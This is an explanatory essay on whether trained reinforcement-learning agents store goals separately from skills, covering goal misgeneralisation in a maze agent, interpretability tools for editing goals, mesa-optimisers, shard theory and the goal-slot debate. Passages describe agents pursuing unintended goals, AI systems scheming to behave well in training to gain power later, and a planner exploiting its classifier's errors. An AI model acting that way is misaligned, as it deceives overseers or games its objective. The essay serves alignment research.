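# Whether trained reinforcement-learning agents encode their goals separately from their skills

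## Goals, skills and what separate encoding would mean

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives observations of its surroundings, such as a picture of a maze, and chooses actions. Sometimes it also receives a number, called the reward, which a designer has tied to some outcome. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Researchers have trained agents this way to play video games and Go, control robots and navigate simulated houses.

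An agent trained to solve mazes seems to have both a skill and a goal, since it can find its way through a maze and it heads for somewhere in particular. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent trained on mazes in which a piece of cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes walks competently to the corner and ignores the cheese. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that in situations unlike those in training, an agent keeps its skills but pursues an unintended goal.

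This behaviour raises the question of whether the network also stores the goal and the skill separately, so that an engineer could find the goal and change it without damaging the skill. The answer depends largely on what "goal", "skill" and "separately" mean.

### How reward shapes an agent

An agent's policy is the function that maps its observations to probabilities of actions. It is usually written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. In the agents discussed here, the policy is a neural network, which uses a long series of simple arithmetic operations to turn the numbers in the input image into one probability per action.

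The network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are set during training and stay constant afterwards. The activations are intermediate results that the network computes afresh from each observation. In a convolutional layer, the standard component for processing images, a small filter slides across the image and computes one activation at each position, producing a grid called a channel. A layer has many filters, each with its own channel. Because a position in the grid corresponds roughly to a position in the image, a channel can work as a kind of map. The network that Mini and colleagues studied has about 3.5 million weights, and the layer they looked at most closely has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, for a total of 32,768.

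The reward affects the weights indirectly. In policy-gradient training, after the agent has acted for a while, the training program calculates an advantage for each action, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. It then adjusts the weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The expectation comes from a second learned function, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The policy is called the actor. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used version of this training, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes several passes of updates over each batch of experience. PPO removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction, for example 20%, away from its value under the policy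 that gathered the batch.

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), notes that an ordinary agent never receives the reward function itself, only the rewards for the steps it takes. So if the agent ends up with anything like a goal, training has put it in the weights through many small corrections to behaviour.

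The critic is a special case because its estimates depend on the goal by design. *Target Driven Visual Navigation with Hybrid Asynchronous Universal Successor Representations* (Siriwardhana, Weerasekera and Nanayakkara, 2018) points out that a robot's value function for reaching the microwave differs from its value function for reaching the sofa. But a trained agent needs only the actor to act. Designers often build the actor and critic as one network with shared layers and separate outputs, so something in the shared layers that looks like an evaluation of outcomes may serve only the critic and have no influence on where the agent goes.

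### Standing goal and current target

The word "goal" covers two things, and they would have to sit in different places.

A standing goal is a lasting preference for some outcomes over others, such as for cheese over bare floor. Training sets this preference and the weights store it, so it stays the same throughout a maze and from one maze to the next. A current target is the object or place the agent is heading for now, such as the square in the fourth row and ninth column. It changes whenever the cheese moves. Because the weights don't change between mazes, the network can represent the current target only in its activations, if it represents it at all.

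An experiment can therefore locate an agent's current target without locating its standing goal, or the reverse. Suppose a researcher edits a few activations and the agent walks to a new square. The edit has changed the current target, but it may not have changed the standing goal. Perhaps it altered only the network's record of where the cheese is, and the agent went to the wrong square because it still preferred cheese. To change the standing goal, the researcher would have to make the agent seek something else in every maze, wherever that thing was.

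The reverse can also occur. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a write-up of experiments on an agent for the survival game Craftax, raises the possibility that an agent represents no goals in its activations but still has "goal weights", weights that evaluate actions by how well they serve a goal. Someone trying to change such an agent's goal would find no goal to edit in its activations, but might succeed by editing its weights.

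Under some definitions of "goal" and "skill", no experiment is needed to tell whether an agent encodes them separately. Colas and colleagues start from a psychological definition of a goal as a mental representation of a future object that the organism is committed to approach or avoid. By that definition, a network that reliably reaches the cheese without representing it has no goal. They also define a skill as a goal together with a policy that reaches it, so a skill cannot exist without its goal. Whether the two are stored separately is an open question only if "skill" means a competence that serves many goals, such as finding a path, avoiding obstacles or crafting a tool. Separate encoding then means that an identifiable part of the network sets the goal, and that an engineer can change that part while leaving the skills intact.

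### Agents that receive their goal as an input

Designers can build the separation into an agent. A goal-conditioned agent takes a description of its goal as a second input, so its policy is π(a|s,g) instead of π(a|s). *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) gives the example of a maze in which any position can be the goal. The designer appends a representation of the goal position to the observation, and the agent uses one policy for all goals. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) defines a goal g by a test f_g(s) that returns 1 if state s satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise.

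The goal description can take almost any form. Zhu, Mottaghi and colleagues (2016), in *Target-driven Visual Navigation in Indoor Scenes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a picture of the destination. Their agent received its camera view and the target picture, earned 10 points on arrival and lost 0.01 for every step. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a Craftax agent that receives its goal as text, through a language encoder whose weights stay fixed during training. The agent uses the same policy weights for every goal.

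Zhu and colleagues contrast their design with the standard one, in which the goal is "hardcoded in neural network parameters" and the agent needs more training to reach a new destination. That description fits the maze agent and most of the other agents whose internals are disputed. They were trained on a single reward and have no input that sets the goal. But "hardcoded" doesn't specify where in the parameters the goal is stored. It might be in a few parameters that someone could find and replace, or it might be in all of them.

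A goal input also doesn't guarantee that the agent encodes goals separately from skills internally. Colas and colleagues observe that a collection of separate policies also fits the formula, if g is a label the agent uses to select a policy. Such an agent would follow g perfectly even though its goals shared no skills. The earliest systems were close to this, with one value function per goal. The universal value function approximator, a single network for all goals, dates from 2015. The two designs differ on a goal that was absent from training, because the agent with separate policies has none for that goal. Siriwardhana and colleagues report that the network of Zhu and colleagues did markedly worse on targets it had not seen in training. Its separation of goals from skills was probably only partial, though poor recognition of the new target pictures could explain some of the drop.

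### A worked case: successor features

One construction from reinforcement learning theory shows what encoding goals separately from skills would look like. It starts from the action-value function Q(s,a), which is the total reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, with rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. An agent that has Q can act by choosing the action with the highest value.

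Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, suppose that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features. The features φ record what happened on the step (did the agent reach cheese? did it reach the corner?), and the weights w give the worth of each such event, so the reward is φ·w. Because w is the same at every step, it comes out of the sum:

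Q(s,a) = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w = ψ(s,a)·w

The vector ψ(s,a) holds the successor features, which are the discounted amounts of cheese and corner the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

Take an agent at a junction.

| Action | ψ: cheese | ψ: corner | Q when w = (1, 0) | Q when w = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
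| Right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

When only cheese is worth anything, w is (1, 0) and the agent goes left. Changing w to (0, 1) makes it go right, with no change to ψ. In general, the value of left exceeds that of right by 0.7 times the difference between the worth of cheese and the worth of the corner, so the agent goes left when cheese is worth more and right when the corner is. Setting w to (−1, 0) makes the agent avoid cheese, since going right then scores −0.2 and going left −0.9, even if no training episode penalised cheese. ψ contains the knowledge of where actions lead, and the two numbers in w are the goal. Barreto and colleagues compare w to the tastes of an animal that is sometimes thirsty and sometimes hungry, and note that when the reward changes, only the module that holds the reward needs relearning.

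The split is less clean than the formula suggests, because ψ holds only under a fixed policy. The 0.9 in the table assumes that an agent which turns left then keeps going towards the cheese. An agent with a habit of going to the corner might turn left and then double back, so its expected cheese would be lower. Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) tested the effect of this on a 10 × 10 grid in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They moved the goal from corner to corner every 100 episodes and let the agent explore at random again after each move. The agent with successor features then averaged 34.5 steps per episode, against 99.5 for one that learned Q without the split. With a constant rate of exploration and a change of goal every 400 episodes, the successor-feature agent learned the first goal but hit the 200-step limit on the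 next, because ψ, which was supposed to hold only skill, also depended on the first goal.

Barreto and colleagues address this by keeping the successor features of several policies, evaluating all of them under the new w, and taking the action with the highest value under any of them. If the stored values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy. A second limit remains, which is that w can only weight the features in φ, so if no feature represents doors, no setting of w produces an agent that seeks doors.

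By contrast, an agent could use a lookup table that stores the action to take in each square of the same grid. If the goal is in the top-right corner, every correct entry is "up" or "right". Moving the goal to the bottom-left corner changes every correct entry to "down" or "left", so the whole table has to be rewritten. The table has no separate parts for the goal and the skill, because each entry combines them. Yet as long as the goal stays where it was in training, the table can behave exactly like the agent with ψ and w. A network with millions of weights might resemble either one or a mixture of the two, and good performance in training does not show which.

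### Tools for looking inside

The least invasive tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to recover a given piece of information from a network's activations without changing them. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard form. The probe multiplies the activations by a learned vector for each possible answer to get a score, then picks the answer with the highest score. Their smallest probes have 160 parameters, so they can do little computation of their own. Because they can still do some, Bush and colleagues train a second probe on the raw observation. If the two do equally well, the probe could have recovered the information directly from the input, and the network may not have computed it.

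This comparison matters a great deal in mazes. The cheese is visible in the picture, so a probe that finds its position in the activations shows at most that the network kept information from its input. It is better to probe for which of two objects the agent will go to, since the picture does not show this. A probe also needs examples with different answers, so a classifier cannot detect a goal that an agent has on every input. Probes can instead look for the agent's current target, or for the goals of an agent that has several.

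And a successful probe does not establish that the network uses the information. For that, researchers have to intervene.

In an ablation, the researcher sets some activations to zero, or to their average, and watches what changes. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* mentions selective ablation as a way to retarget the maze network. The method is crude because those activations may never be zero in normal operation, so the agent may fail because its activations are unusual rather than because it lacks the information that was removed.

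Resampling avoids most of this trouble because every value it inserts comes from a real input. As Mini and colleagues define it, the researcher runs the network on maze B and copies the chosen activations into its run on maze A. Copying from a maze with the cheese in the same place serves as a control. If the chosen channels carry only the position of the cheese, this should change nothing, while copying from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should send the agent to where the cheese was in that maze.

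A steering vector is a fixed pattern that researchers add to or subtract from an agent's activations. They usually compute it by taking two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The same pattern applies to every later input, so a steering vector can push the agent towards a lasting change of preference, whereas an edit at one position on the map only moves the current target.

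The remaining tools work on weights. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished network, here with a different reward, and every weight is free to move. Grafting then asks which of those movements mattered. The researcher copies a small set of weights from the fine-tuned network into the original one:

θ_graft = γ⊙θ_new + (1 − γ)⊙θ_old

The mask γ is 1 for each weight to copy and 0 for each weight to leave alone, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, 2023) found that for a language model fine-tuned to classify text, a mask that copies 0.01% of the weights recovers at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to facts that language models learn in fine-tuning.

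Two findings by Panigrahi and colleagues are reasons for caution in applying grafting to goals. First, the weights that moved furthest made a poor mask when the mask was small, so the researchers had to search for a good one by optimisation. Second, after training with AdamW, a common optimiser, no small mask worked well unless the training had included a penalty on weight movement. *Searching for Goals*, which describes grafting on a Craftax agent, uses such a penalty but selects the weights that changed most. Grafting is also harder to interpret when the new reward calls for new abilities. An agent that starts to earn reward for killing cows, one of the rewards in that work, may learn to fight better as well as to prefer cows, and the weights that moved will then reflect both changes.

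### What would count as evidence

If a network encodes its current target separately from its skills, its activations should show a particular set of patterns.

- A probe reads the target better from the activations than from the observation alone.
- Editing those activations changes the destination. Without this, the information may be present and idle.
- Navigation survives the edit. The agent takes a sensible route to the new place, around the walls, about as reliably as it would if the designer had moved the real object there. An agent that wanders has lost something other than its target.
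- One site serves several goals. If the same few channels hold the target whether it is a key, a gem or a piece of cheese, they look like a general slot for goals. Channels that respond to cheese alone could be a cheese detector with a direct line to the motor output.
- An experimenter can set the site to goals that never earned reward in training. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent*, which describes a small agent that trained on two similar objectives in rapid alternation, names this as a hope: to edit the agent into completing an objective it never trained on.

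A network with one circuit for cheese and another for the corner could pass the first three of these without having a general slot for goals. The last is the hardest to pass and the most informative, because an agent that only retrieves one of several stored policies will fail it.

Evidence that a standing goal is encoded separately has to come from the weights. The set of weights that changes with the reward should be small. It should also be the same across seeds, the random numbers that govern a training run. If two fine-tuning runs start from the same network and use the same new reward but change different weights, there is little reason to think either set stores the goal. Individual weights do not correspond between networks trained separately from scratch, so in that case the most one could hope for is the same layer or the same kind of component. Finally, sets for different goals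 should combine, so that grafting the weights for cows and the weights for saplings into one agent makes it seek both. In the worked case, the vector w has all these properties and the lookup table has none of them.

Redirecting an agent by changing a small set of weights is weak evidence on its own that the agent encodes its goals separately from its skills, because new skills may also occupy small sets of weights. Panigrahi and colleagues found small regions for abilities such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, a result they call "skill localization". These regions were nearly disjoint from one task to the next and could be partly combined. A useful control would be to fine-tune the same agent on a new skill with its goal unchanged, and check whether the weights that change differ from those that change with a new goal.

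All of these tests change the goal and check whether the skill survives, but an experimenter can also damage a skill and check whether the goal survives. If the two are encoded separately, an agent that has lost whatever keeps it off the walls should blunder and take detours but still head for the cheese. If every such ablation also disrupts the agent's choice of target, the goal depends on the same machinery as the skill, and one can say at most that the goal is editable. The test is hard to run because experimenters usually infer an agent's goal from where it arrives, and an agent that cannot walk properly may never arrive anywhere. They need a sign of the choice that comes before most of the walking. One such sign is the route the agent takes at what Mini and colleagues call a decision square, the point in a maze where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide.

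## Theoretical arguments for and against a separate goal

Several theorists have tried to work out whether training tends to produce networks like the lookup table or networks like ψ and w. They reason from how training works and what tasks require. Most of their arguments are about neural networks in general, including ones far larger than a maze agent's.

### Why training might produce a search

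The case for separation starts with *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. The definition depends on the algorithm the system runs. A chess program that compares possible moves is an optimiser. A bottle cap is not, even though it keeps water in a bottle very well, because the only searching happened when a person designed it.

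Training is an optimiser, since it searches for weights that earn reward. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it may find weights that implement a second optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser. In a maze, such a network would generate possible routes, score them by where they end, and take the first step of the best one. The scoring rule is its mesa-objective, or learned internal objective. Programmers don't write this rule; training keeps whatever rule earned reward, and after training the agent acts on that rule alone. In their example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The rules "ends at a door" and "ends at something red" work equally well in these mazes, but they score routes differently when the agent meets a blue door.

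Their main reason to expect a search is that the agent faces varied situations. They give a toy model in which the environment has N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a budget P of optimisation, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. If training spends the whole budget on tuning responses, each situation gets P/N bits. It can instead spend f(x) bits on building a search that contributes x bits in whatever situation the agent meets. Each situation then gets

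(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. The tuning has to be shared among the N situations, but the search works at full strength in all of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that P = 100 and f(x) = x². With one situation, the best choice is x = 0.5, which raises the total only from 100 bits to 100.25, so a search is barely worth building. With 20 situations, the best choice is x = 10, which uses all 100 bits and gives every situation 10 bits, compared with 5 from tuning alone. The result assumes that building a search takes the same number of bits however many situations there are, which Hubinger and colleagues defend only as roughly true.

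They also argue that an agent trained on only one maze might still learn a general procedure for solving mazes if training favours simple networks, because the procedure takes less space to write down than a list of every turn in a long maze.

Other considerations make search less likely. Search takes time, and a network without memory has to finish it in a single pass. Training also changes the weights in small steps, and a partial search algorithm may earn no more reward than none. Hubinger and colleagues thought that most networks of their day were collections of tuned heuristics, because developers spent far more computation on training them than on running them. They conjecture that a penalty on description length favours mesa-optimisers, while a penalty on running time disfavours them.

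Even if the argument succeeds, it supports a separate goal less than it seems to. In the toy model, the situations vary, which for a maze agent means that the mazes vary. An agent trained on thousands of mazes with the cheese always near one corner needs a flexible way to find routes, but not a flexible way to choose where they end. A mesa-optimiser has an explicit objective by definition, but that objective may still be hard to replace because the rest of the search may have adapted to it.

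### Replacing the target of a search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes a method called retargeting the search. If an AI system has developed a general-purpose search and an internal concept of something its designers would like it to pursue, such as what the user intends, researchers with good enough tools could find both and make the concept the search's target. This would remove any mismatch between the objective that designers trained for and the one the network learned, though the designers would still have to pick a good target. Wentworth does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

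In the comments under the post, Wentworth explains why a learned search should have a replaceable target. Searching for a solution to a problem often involves searching for solutions to smaller problems. To reach cheese behind a locked door, an agent must first reach the key, so it is useful to have one procedure that can run on "reach the key" and then on "reach the cheese". Such a procedure has to accept its target as an input. An experimenter would change only the final target, which the others serve, and leave the smaller searches alone.

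An agent with a single reward may still pursue many subgoals, which supply the variety of goals that the toy model lacked. Each subgoal uses the input that sets the target. The argument is much stronger for agents that collect keys and craft tools than for an agent that only walks to cheese. Wentworth also gives the example of an acquaintance whose job had included prototyping an office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas, which suggests that a person has some general ability that can take on almost any task.

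A commenter on the post objected that search takes too much computation to determine most of a network's behaviour. A network limited to 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and then its behaviour depends mostly on which plans it generated. Replacing the rule that picks among ten plans does not help much if all ten lead to the old goal.

Wentworth replied that efficient searches need not work by brute force, and the discussion turned to A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes. A* explores squares in order of the steps taken so far plus an estimate of the steps remaining. With a good estimate, it explores few squares in the wrong direction. The commenter worried that these estimates are specific to the goal, so an experimenter would have to replace them along with the target. Wentworth answered that a search can generate them by relaxing the problem.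 For example, if the walls of a maze are ignored, the remaining distance is a straight line, and that estimate works for any start and destination.

Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with heuristics for judging whether a move helps to win. Someone who wanted it to maximise its number of pawns instead could keep the search, but the heuristics and the table of solved endgames would be useless.

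In the maze, the same disagreement is about which distance estimate training finds. If the cheese is always in the top-right corner, a network can use the rule "squares further up and to the right are closer". This rule takes little computation and works about as well as the straight-line distance to a separately represented target. But if an experimenter then moves the target to the bottom left, the rule sends the search to the wrong part of the maze first, and a network with little computation to spare may never find the route. Wentworth's reply establishes that general estimates exist, but not that training produces them rather than specialised ones when the goal never moves. By the end of the exchange, the first commenter accepted Wentworth's design as plausible but still expected trained systems to be more closely tuned to their training tasks.

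### A theorem about agents with many goals

An agent that chooses actions by search needs a model of what those actions lead to, and its goal is replaceable only if that model also works for other goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have such a model, in the sense that an algorithm can recover it from the agent's policy.

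The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent observes the state completely, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. The environment's transition function, which gives the probability P(s′|s,a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, never changes. The agent is goal-conditioned, and its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as "reach this state, then that one", or choices between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any policy could achieve, so δ bounds its regret, meaning its failure rate relative to the best policy.

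Under these assumptions, and for n greater than 1, the policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a transition happens half the time and an agent matches the best possible success rate on sequences of 51 subgoals, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only a quarter as often as the best policy, the bound doubles to 0.2. So even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences.

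The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose pressing a lever opens a gate with probability 0.7, which the experimenter doesn't know. Before pressing the lever ten times, the agent must commit to one of two outcomes by stepping left for "the gate opens at most k times" or right for "it opens more than k times". If k is 6, stepping right succeeds 65% of the time and stepping left 35%. If k is 7, stepping left succeeds 62% of the time and stepping right 38%. An agent with a δ of 0.1 cannot choose the worse option in either case, so it switches from right to left when k rises from 6 to 7. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the gate opens on roughly two-thirds of presses or a little more. Longer sequences of presses give more precise estimates.

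Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal even though its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

Uniform competence is a demanding assumption, since real agents do well on some goals and fail completely on others. Richens and colleagues therefore tested a simplified version of their algorithm on such agents, in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. It still recovered the transition function with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) replaces the assumption with one that applies to a single transition at a time. It uses goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition, so an agent that is competent at those goals must have learned that part of the environment, however it performs on other goals.

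In the theorem, the experimenter gives the agent its goals and learns what it knows by varying them. The maze agent has no input for a goal, so nobody can test it this way, and the theorem is not evidence about where a network stores the one goal it was trained on.

The theorem also does not establish how a goal-conditioned agent arranges its knowledge. An agent made of separate policies, one per goal, would satisfy the assumptions if each policy were good enough. The algorithm would recover the transition function from this agent too, even though no part of it held a shared model. Richens and colleagues are clear that they prove a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. The theorem makes it more plausible that flexible agents have knowledge that could serve many goals, but researchers have to examine an agent's internals to find out whether that knowledge is separate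 from the goal.

### Many drives instead of one goal

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed as an account of human values, suggests that trained agents may not have a single goal to find. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes shards as influences on decisions that form through reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then recur in similar situations. The person develops a drive towards friendship that affects some decisions strongly and others hardly at all.

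Reinforcement learning in a maze could work similarly. If the cheese is always near the top-right corner, approaching visible cheese and heading for the corner both lead to reward, so training strengthens both tendencies. In a new maze with the cheese elsewhere, the agent would follow whichever tendency is stronger there, which may depend on how near the cheese is. This would explain why the agent ignores the cheese only some of the time. Later activation experiments on the maze agent found some patterns of this kind.

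*Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares shard theory with psychology and neuroscience. Its emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but the theory leaves out top-down influences that may make the brain's learned values less tied to particular contexts. For example, someone who comes to think of friendship as important in general may act on that belief in situations unlike any that were rewarding before. This objection is reasonable for people and perhaps for large language models, but weaker for a small maze network, which may have no general concepts to exert such an influence.

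A different reply is that several drives could share one skill. In successor-feature notation, shard theory can be read as replacing the constant w with w(s), which varies with the situation. The agent would then have no single fixed goal, but the part that weighs cheese against the corner could remain separate from the part that predicts where actions lead.

This arrangement would lack the constant w that the original relied on. If w changes as the agent moves, the agent may turn towards the cheese at one square and turn back at the next, because ψ was calculated on the assumption that it would carry on. Turning back like this where the balance of drives shifts would be a sign of shards, since an agent with one stable goal has no reason to do it unless its skills are poor.

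### The dispute over a goal slot

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two ways an agent could be organised. In clean goal-directedness, the agent's cognition divides into a goal and an engine that pursues it. In messy goal-directedness, final goals, subgoals, abilities and beliefs are mixed together. Carlsmith observes that talk of AI systems with different goals tends to assume the clean picture, with the same engine pursuing different goals. Some of this talk treats an agent as having what Carlsmith calls a "goal slot", whose contents someone could replace while the engine keeps working smoothly.

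Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the idea of a separate goal slot. Their main target is the argument that scheming is likely because far more possible goals would lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. They reply that counting possibilities does not show how likely each one is. Their criticism of goal slots is a second argument, which Belrose later described as "an argument in the alternative", for readers who think that counting is legitimate if goals are more fundamental than behaviour.

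Belrose and Pope favour goal reductionism, their term for the view that training produces heuristics that different contexts activate, and that people then describe the resulting behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. They also give an engineering reason to doubt that training would build a separate slot for the goal. An agent that can accept any goal has to learn and store information that is useless for its present one, and it can't use shortcuts that work only for that goal. If the cheese in a maze is always in the top right, such an agent would still have to learn good routes to the bottom left, which earn it no reward.

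They add that engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling one from separately trained modules. This is weaker evidence, because a network trained as a whole could still develop its own modules.

The best reply to the argument that a separate goal slot takes too many resources is that the slot justifies them when goals vary, and Wentworth's point about subgoals suggests that they often do. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay also pointed out that a program consisting of "the goal is", followed by whatever is stored there, is very short. A general search is short too, while a large set of specialised heuristics is long but runs faster. The disagreement therefore depends on how strongly training favours networks that are simple to describe over networks that get good results with little computation per decision, which is an empirical question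 about training and network size.

Belrose and Pope also argue that a system's explicit objective may have little to do with its behavior. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates the risk that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk. When N is modest, the chosen plan depends mostly on what the language model tends to propose. When N is enormous, the system finds plans that exploit the classifier's errors rather than becoming skilled at avoiding lawsuits. For example, it might have the staff clean the surgical room forever and never operate.

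The example is a good objection to treating an internal score as the system's true goal. But the system it describes does have a separate, replaceable objective, since an engineer could swap the classifier for one that estimates cost without changing the language model. The planner would then choose the proposal with the lowest estimated cost, but all N proposals would still be the kind of plan the language model tends to write. A component can therefore be easy to find and replace but still have limited control over behaviour. Researchers who edit a component of an agent need to measure how far the edit redirects the agent, as well as whether it has an effect.

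The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots, given that evolution rewarded both equally. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog's goal has no such precise content. This is the same problem as the red doors, and they may be right about a frog that never meets a black dot other than a fly. But an experimenter can test a trained network in a maze with blue doors. Belrose and Pope themselves hold that two agents with different goals must behave differently in some possible situation. A reductionist can therefore accept that editing one small part of a network changes which goal best describes it. Their philosophical claim about goals doesn't settle whether goals are encoded separately, but the argument from expense does bear on that question.

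### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Even if goals are patterns in behaviour, we cannot work out an agent's goal without further assumptions, no matter how long we watch it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but its mathematics applies to any agent.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that takes a reward function and produces a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's skill and mistakes. An observer who knows the agent's policy π in every possible state looks for pairs with p(R) = π. But every reward function belongs to some such pair, because one can define a planner that ignores its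 input and always produces π.

Consider an agent at a junction that always goes to the cheese and never to the corner. The table gives three descriptions of it. The last two columns show what would happen if each description were literally true of the network and someone overwrote the stored reward.

| Planner | Stored reward (cheese, corner) | Goes to | After overwriting with (0, 1) | After overwriting with (0, −1) |
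|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | (1, 0) | cheese | corner | cheese |
| Perfect minimiser | (−1, 0) | cheese | cheese | corner |
| Ignores the reward | (0, 0) | cheese | cheese | cheese |

A perfect maximiser of a reward R and a perfect minimiser of −R have the same policy everywhere. An agent that gets the cheese in a maze every time could therefore be a maximiser that likes cheese and is good at getting it, or a minimiser that hates cheese but always fails to avoid it. Observing the agent, in this maze or any other, cannot show which description is correct.

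Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a preference for simple explanations does not justify dismissing the minimiser, even though most people would find it absurd and simplicity is the natural argument against it. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs, so the two pairs are almost equally simple. The pair that ignores its reward is always about as simple as the simplest correct pair, because any correct pair generates the policy, and a short extra program turns the policy into the planner that always produces it.

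Their proof requires a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which any chosen pair has a one-character name. They also argue, less formally, that the sensible description of a human is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must specify every human bias in detail.

An observer can infer an agent's goal from its behaviour by assuming that the agent is rational. If the agent is known to be optimal, watching it in enough different environments determines its reward function, up to changes of scale that don't affect its choices. But this assumption is least safe when the goal may have misgeneralised. An agent that walks past the cheese to the corner could be good at pursuing corners or bad at pursuing cheese. Assuming that it is rational presupposes the first explanation, while assuming that its goal is the reward it was trained on presupposes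 the second.

Looking inside the network helps because the policy is the only evidence considered in the proof. Networks with identical policies can compute them differently, and the three agents differ in the last two columns of the table. If a researcher can find the stored reward and overwrite it, they can identify the planner from the results. The lookup table from the worked case is close to the agent in the third row, since it has no stored reward to overwrite.

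Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. A network might store the numbers (1, 0), flip their signs in the next layer to get (-1, 0), and pick the lower one. One can call this maximising the first pair or minimising the second, and both descriptions give the same prediction for every edit.

A more serious difficulty is where to draw the line between the planner and the reward. A maze network might record where the cheese is, convert this into a map of how attractive each square is, and then choose a step. Editing either the record or the map could redirect the agent, but the record looks more like a belief and the map more like a goal. To distinguish them, the researcher would have to change the map while leaving the record intact, and show that other parts of the network still use the record correctly. Even then, the researcher would know what the goal is only for the situations tested.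 A map that gives the cheese's square a high value in every tested maze might do the same for any yellow object.

### What each view predicts

If a trained agent runs a search with a replaceable target, a single edit to that target should let us send the agent to any square it can reach, including squares where it never earned reward. It should also take an efficient route on the first attempt. Wentworth's argument about subgoals implies that such a search is more likely in an agent that has to fetch keys or make tools than in one that only looks for cheese. Some researchers have since looked directly for signs of learned planning in several kinds of agents.

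If the Stockfish objection is right, edits should work well near the training targets and less well further away. Shortcuts that suit the old goal would remain after the edit, so the agent would take longer routes to unfamiliar targets and get stuck more often. A researcher who tried only a few squares around the usual corner would see the edits work well and might wrongly conclude that the target was fully replaceable.

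If shard theory is right, there should be several places to edit, each affecting how attractive one kind of thing is to the agent, and the size of the effect should depend on the context. Removing the agent's attraction to the cheese should leave its attraction to the corner about as strong as before. The agent should still navigate well if the drives share the same skill, but if each drive has its own way of moving through the maze, removing one would also remove some skill.

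Messy goal-directedness implies that editing an agent's goal damages its skills, and that damaging its skills changes what it pursues. This is a matter of degree, which researchers can measure by how much less reliably an agent navigates after an edit.

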